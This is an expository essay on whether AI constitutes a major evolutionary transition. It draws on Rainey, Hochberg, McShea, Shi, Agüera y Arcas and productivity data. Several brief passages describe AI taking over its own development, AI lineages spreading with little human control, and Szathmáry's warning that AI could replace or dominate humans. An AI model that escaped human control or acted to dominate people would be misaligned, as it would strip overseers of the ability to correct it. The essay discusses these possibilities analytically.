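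AI models now write code and run experiments that go into their successors, which is part of what Tegmark's third stage requires. People still set the direction and approve the results, but Mowshowitz thinks AI might take over the whole process within a year if present trends continue. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will matter less than others expect. They argue on AI as Normal Technology that the main limits on AI's power lie outside it, in organisations, laws and physical experiments, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

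Independence in hardware is much further away. Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, writes that AI is moving towards copying itself with no human involvement, except perhaps for a supply of energy. Programs such as computer malware, Sherwin's own example, already copy themselves, but they copy only the file. A cell copies its DNA and also builds the enzymes that read it, while a model needs chips that it didn't make, in a building that people connected to the power grid. In this respect a model is more like a virus, which can't reproduce without its host's machinery.

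### A billion users and ordinary productivity

AI has spread unusually fast by one measure. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. No earlier milestone reached so many people so quickly. But ChatGPT runs on phones and computers that people already owned, whereas early printers had to cast their own type. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week also counts the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

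Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about the stage after people start using a product, when organisations have to change how they work. The evidence from that stage is less dramatic. In an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, the AI researcher François Chollet says that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end, not even a translator's. Thompson adds that employment and wages have both risen for radiologists, whose jobs once seemed especially vulnerable.

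Clinical trials are one such bottleneck. Even if an AI could design a promising drug in an afternoon, testing it in trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that this will slow progress, but they treat the delay as partly changeable and want people to ask whether trials could be made faster, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour of work in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour doubles about every 33 years. This growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and similar to the average since the 1940s, so it shows no sign of a new growth mode.

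We can't work out AI's contribution from the 2.1% figure, because nobody knows how productivity would have grown without it. We would also expect this figure at this stage whether AI turned out to be very important or only moderately so, since even computers took decades to raise productivity. The figure is therefore evidence against predictions of an economic explosion by 2026, but not against Qi's or Harari's views, which don't require one that soon.

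Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" has done well so far, but the main test will be productivity growth through the early 2030s. If American productivity grew by 10% a year over that period, output per hour would double in about seven years, and the forecast would be wrong. Growth of 2% or 3% a year would support it, even if AI kept proving famous theorems.

### How AI does on each criterion

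| Criterion | What computers already had | What AI adds | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Nearly perfect copies of any file | Files that contain skills nobody wrote down | Yes, though the accuracy comes from computing |
| Range | Storage of text, sound, pictures and video | Working with what they mean, and turning one into another | Yes |
| Speed | Very fast execution of written procedures | Fast work on tasks that take skilled people days | Yes, if the answer can be checked |
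| Interpretation | None beyond the programmer's rules | Handling ordinary language and unfamiliar problems | In part: mathematics and much of coding, but not open-ended research |
| New knowledge | Results of searches and calculations that people designed | Proofs that use new methods | Yes in mathematics, in part elsewhere |
| Independence | Almost none | A growing share of the work on its own software | In part for software, only a forecast for hardware, energy and goals |

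AI inherits its accuracy and most of its range from digital computers, so Gillings and colleagues have good reason to treat it as part of the digital transition. The rows on interpretation and new knowledge are harder to explain that way. In principle, a 1990 computer with unlimited speed and memory could have found the proofs of 2026 by trying every possible proof in turn. On real machines that search is far too slow for hard problems, so a person usually had to work out a method first. The 2026 proofs show that a person no longer always has to. The change is therefore mainly in processing, as it was with nervous systems. Qi puts more weight on the copying of know-how. The evidence there is mixed, because the skills that models have absorbed best are those with answers a program can check.

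The last row matters less for AI's place on the list than it may seem. Clay tablets, printing presses and computers all depended on people for materials and goals, so excluding AI for this reason would also exclude writing, printing and computing. Only DNA and nervous systems have worked without people. Full independence would take AI beyond the human milestones, and it is the part of the case with the least evidence so far.

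## Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?

However many theorems AI proves, that will not make it a transition in individuality, the kind that produces a new reproducing whole. On this stricter criterion, AI counts only if people and AI systems together form something new that evolves by natural selection. Three things would have to be true of the human–AI pair, and not just of the person:

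- Variation: pairs differ from one another.
- Reproduction: pairs give rise to new pairs, and some leave more than others.
- Inheritance: a new pair resembles the pair it came from more than it resembles other pairs.

Dependence alone would not make humans and AI a new evolutionary individual. Someone with very poor eyesight may be helpless without glasses, but their children do not inherit those glasses; an optician makes new ones to fit the children's eyes.

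### How surroundings can make a group reproduce

Groups of cells have become individuals many times, but it is hard to explain how they began to reproduce as groups. Natural selection can improve a group's way of reproducing only if groups already reproduce. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks the surroundings can do the job at first. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, calls this ecological scaffolding. His example is a pond in which microbes can get enough oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface:

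1. A single cell settles on each reed, and its descendants grow into a mat. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge, so the mats can differ.
2. Eventually a mat gets too heavy and collapses. A cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one on the empty reed, so in effect the other mat has reproduced.
3. The new mat resembles the old one because it grew from one of its cells.

The cells need no special ability to live as a group. Mats that last longer have more chances to spread, so selection begins to favour cells that build durable mats, even if those cells divide more slowly. Rainey expects mats to eventually evolve their own ways of spreading, after which they would no longer need the reeds.

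He also reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on partnerships between different cells. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical except for a fluorescent protein, so that an evenly mixed community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new ones, and discarded the rest. They repeated this for 35 rounds.

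When they chose the 30 communities at random, green cells took over because they grew faster. Even a small advantage adds up. If the ratio of green to red rose by 10% each round, an even mixture would be about 97% green after 35 rounds. When they instead chose the 30 communities closest to yellow, the mixture persisted because selection among communities overcame the competition between cells inside them.

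Inheritance in these communities was still poor. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will usually contain between 40 and 60 green ones, and the bacteria had no way to correct the error. Rainey expects them to evolve one eventually. A mutant red cell might stick to green ones, so that the two colours travel together. More of that community's offspring would then be yellow, and its descendants would spread. In a mathematical model that Rainey cites, cells evolved ways of restoring the balance, and communities kept resembling their parents without any scaffold. The experiment did not get that far, and its yellow communities lasted because two people kept choosing them.

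### From bacteria to families

In the society Rainey imagines, the scaffold for humans and AI would be a rule requiring everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. People already vary, reproduce and inherit, and the rule would make their AI do the same alongside them. If some combinations of person and AI left more children, those combinations would become more common. People could manage without their devices at first, but Rainey expects selection to make them increasingly dependent. He thinks such a transition could happen soon, and notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

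The same logic applies to people as to bacteria, since selection works on anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, but it would act much more slowly in people. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take about a thousand years. Rogers and McConnell also prevented half of the communities from reproducing, and an AI assistant is unlikely to have such a strong effect on whether people have children.

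Inheritance is a bigger problem. Animal breeders use a simple formula for how much a trait changes in one generation:

change = inheritance × selection

Here selection is the difference between the average parent and the population average, and inheritance is the share of that difference that reaches the offspring. Suppose the assistants of people who become parents are 10 points more cautious than average. If their children's assistants keep 80% of the difference, the next generation's assistants will be 8 points more cautious. But if the manufacturer's updates leave only 5% of it, the change is half a point. Today's assistants are much closer to the second case, because a few companies supply and update the models for everyone.

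Rainey considers the objection that AI is no different from a hammer, which also affects survival and can be passed from parents to children. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster. But this learning also weakens inheritance, because an assistant that learns quickly from a child will soon stop resembling the one the parents had.

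He is more worried that a government or religious group could write the rule and use its control over what passes between devices to steer the behaviour of every later generation.

### Three routes to a combined individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and fellow evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg consider a system spread throughout society instead of a device in each family. They describe it as "nonreplicating, yet unified in function" and model it on the eukaryotic cell, which began as a loose association between two microbes. AI would coordinate memory and decisions, somewhat as the nucleus coordinates a cell, while people would supply reproduction, energy and bodies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see today, such as AI's influence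 on people's choice of partners and careers.

Rainey and Hochberg admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the two microbes had separate ancestors, while people made AI. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that a new partner can also come from inside a lineage. The contagious tumours that spread among Tasmanian devils, for example, began as one animal's cells and now evolve as a separate lineage. Those tumours harm their hosts, but he thinks something produced this way could instead become part of a new evolutionary individual. He sets out three routes by which this could happen with humans and AI.

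| Route | What happens | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI combination reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | A lasting system changes the conditions in which people live and have children | No, developers update it | No |
| Partnership | AI lineages evolve separately, then they and people come to depend on each other | Yes | Yes, if the two come to reproduce together |
| Inherited AI | Children receive an AI shaped by their parents' use | Yes, by copying from parent to child | Yes |

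Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, so the models change cumulatively without having parents or offspring. The models may affect which people have more children, but that is also true of farming and cities. A child of two ChatGPT users doesn't inherit a human–AI combination and can open an account like anyone else.

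A partnership would need AI that evolves by itself. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry argue that such systems may soon emerge. Humans might control which ones reproduce, as breeders do with dogs, or the systems might compete and spread with little control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that the conditions for evolution already exist, since people copy models, the copies vary, and developers reuse the ones that work best. But it doesn't count current trends as evidence of a major transition, because similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

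Evolving AI would not need to partner with humans. In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warned of a major transition in which AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". If AI replaced humans, the new evolutionary individuals would not include them.

Rainey also suggests that businesses could act as a scaffold. Businesses vary and compete but seldom reproduce. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring a company's structure. If AI agents held most of a company's knowledge, the company could copy the agents, hire a few people and start a second company much like the first. Competition would then favour the companies that copied themselves best.

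Restaurant chains already copy their branches in a similar way, using manuals and standard kitchens. A new branch can closely resemble an old one, but it recruits its cooks, who are not the children of the old branch's cooks and can resign. Copying AI agents could make the branches more alike, but it would not tie anyone's reproduction to the company's. Selection could act on such companies as wholes, but much more would have to change for their staff to become parts of an organism.

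If a combined individual did emerge, people might not be in charge of it. Rainey points out that one of the two microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. He sees no reason in evolutionary theory why humans should get the better role just because they made AI. Hochberg, however, says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement that such a change need not be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But it was the combined organisms that became more complex and stable, which is little reassurance to someone worried about becoming part of one.

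Neither of them says the transition will happen. The Max Planck Society describes Rainey's 2026 paper as an attempt to state the conditions under which biologists could recognise such a transition.

### AI as one more merger

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, sets no such conditions. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) presents evolution as a long series of mergers in which simpler things join to make more complex ones. In its chapter *Evolutionary Transition* (Antikythera), he states that the emergence of AI marks a major evolutionary transition.

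Some of his evidence comes from computer experiments. In *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, Crockett (2025) interviews him about one that began with thousands of random strings of code that did nothing. After enough interactions, some of the strings began to propagate themselves. He takes this to show that function can arise without a designer. He also holds that living things tend to join into larger ones as soon as they exist.

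In a conversation with Benjamin Bratton about the book, Agüera y Arcas says that mergers happen all the time and at every scale. Termites can eat wood only because microbes in their guts digest it. In his view, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry just picked out the biggest cases. Bratton asks whether the joining of human and machine intelligence would be something like a ninth stage. Agüera y Arcas says yes, and his criterion is "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale".

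That criterion includes the Industrial Revolution, which he mentions, although no new kind of individual reproduced. Like other definitions based on importance, it can't support a forecast. If mergers are as common as he says, most must be minor, so calling AI a merger doesn't show how important it is.

Agüera y Arcas doesn't expect AI to replace people. He notes that bacteria are still here long after eukaryotes appeared, and that they gained new places to live, including animals' guts. But those bacteria stayed independent, and Rainey's warning concerns the ones that became mitochondria.

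### Have societies become individuals without AI?

If AI is to join people into a single larger whole, it matters how far human societies had already gone in that direction. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares them with bodies and insect colonies, and doubts that they have gone very far:

- Their boundaries are blurred. Someone may belong to a family, a tennis club, a profession and a country, all of which overlap. A cell belongs to one body.
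- They rarely reproduce. Selection builds complex adaptations by choosing among many offspring, whereas societies mostly just last or grow.
- Their members' roles are reversible. A liver cell never becomes a nerve cell, but a firefighter can become a pianist. Nor do people divide into breeders and sterile workers, as ants do.
- Their members have kept their parts. Cells in a body have fewer internal parts than free-living single cells, but McShea knows of no comparable loss in people.

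McShea calls his evidence impressionistic and says that each point needs proper measurement. He also allows that societies may have become individuals by an entirely different route. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, thinks societies are in the process of becoming individuals. Over 12,000 years, the largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations has risen from between two and four to several thousand. Since the first cities, few people have had all the skills needed to leave and start an independent society.

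Carmel concedes that even a society of billions has no specialised breeders, but argues that a transition driven by culture doesn't need them. Yet size, specialisation and dependence can all increase without a new reproducing entity emerging. Rainey himself thinks it extremely unlikely that societies will become individuals. He compares one society displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain, which changes the population without creating a new kind of organism.

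McShea's first two reasons are a serious problem for an AI spread throughout society. People in rival companies and countries already consult the same few models, which connects groups that would have to be separate for selection to act on them. If one system eventually served the whole world, it would have no competitors, so there would be no population for selection to act on. Rainey's family devices avoid both problems because each person–device pair has a clear boundary and reproduces when the person does.

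Roles and lost body parts give no better evidence that humans and AI form an evolutionary individual than that societies do. Someone who relies on a phone for directions may get worse at finding the way through lack of practice, but they haven't lost a body part and could learn again.

### One mind, or one unit of selection?

When people talk about humans merging with AI, they often mean in thinking rather than in reproduction. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. An evolutionary individual is something that selection acts on as a unit. A cognitive individual, in Shi's sense, keeps, uses and revises its picture of events as a single system. An oak tree is an evolutionary individual but not a cognitive one. A person and an AI could become a single cognitive individual without producing combined offspring.

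Shi describes five levels of integration, from using AI as an occasional tool to sharing one system of memory and thought with it. Many people now use AI to find and organise information, which is the second level. The highest level remains "not established". Heavy reliance isn't enough to reach it, just as a navigation system is still an outside aid to a driver who may be unable to get anywhere without it.

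To show the highest level, researchers would need to find influence in both directions. Suppose a person and an AI both keep a record of a family quarrel. The person's later recollections would have to change the AI's record, and the AI's record would have to change how the person remembers the quarrel and deals with the family afterwards. The person would also need to be able to correct the AI. Shi presents this demanding standard as a theoretical choice, so someone with a looser idea of a mind could reasonably set a lower one.

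AI could fail both tests and still change the world enormously. McShea has no doubt that the rise of human societies was a major event in the history of life, whether or not those societies are individuals. An AI that did most of the world's paid work would have vast effects, but it would not form a new evolutionary individual with people who went on having children in the usual way. If a small religious community followed Rainey's rule for a thousand years, its families and their devices might well become a new kind of individual, though hardly anyone outside the community would notice.
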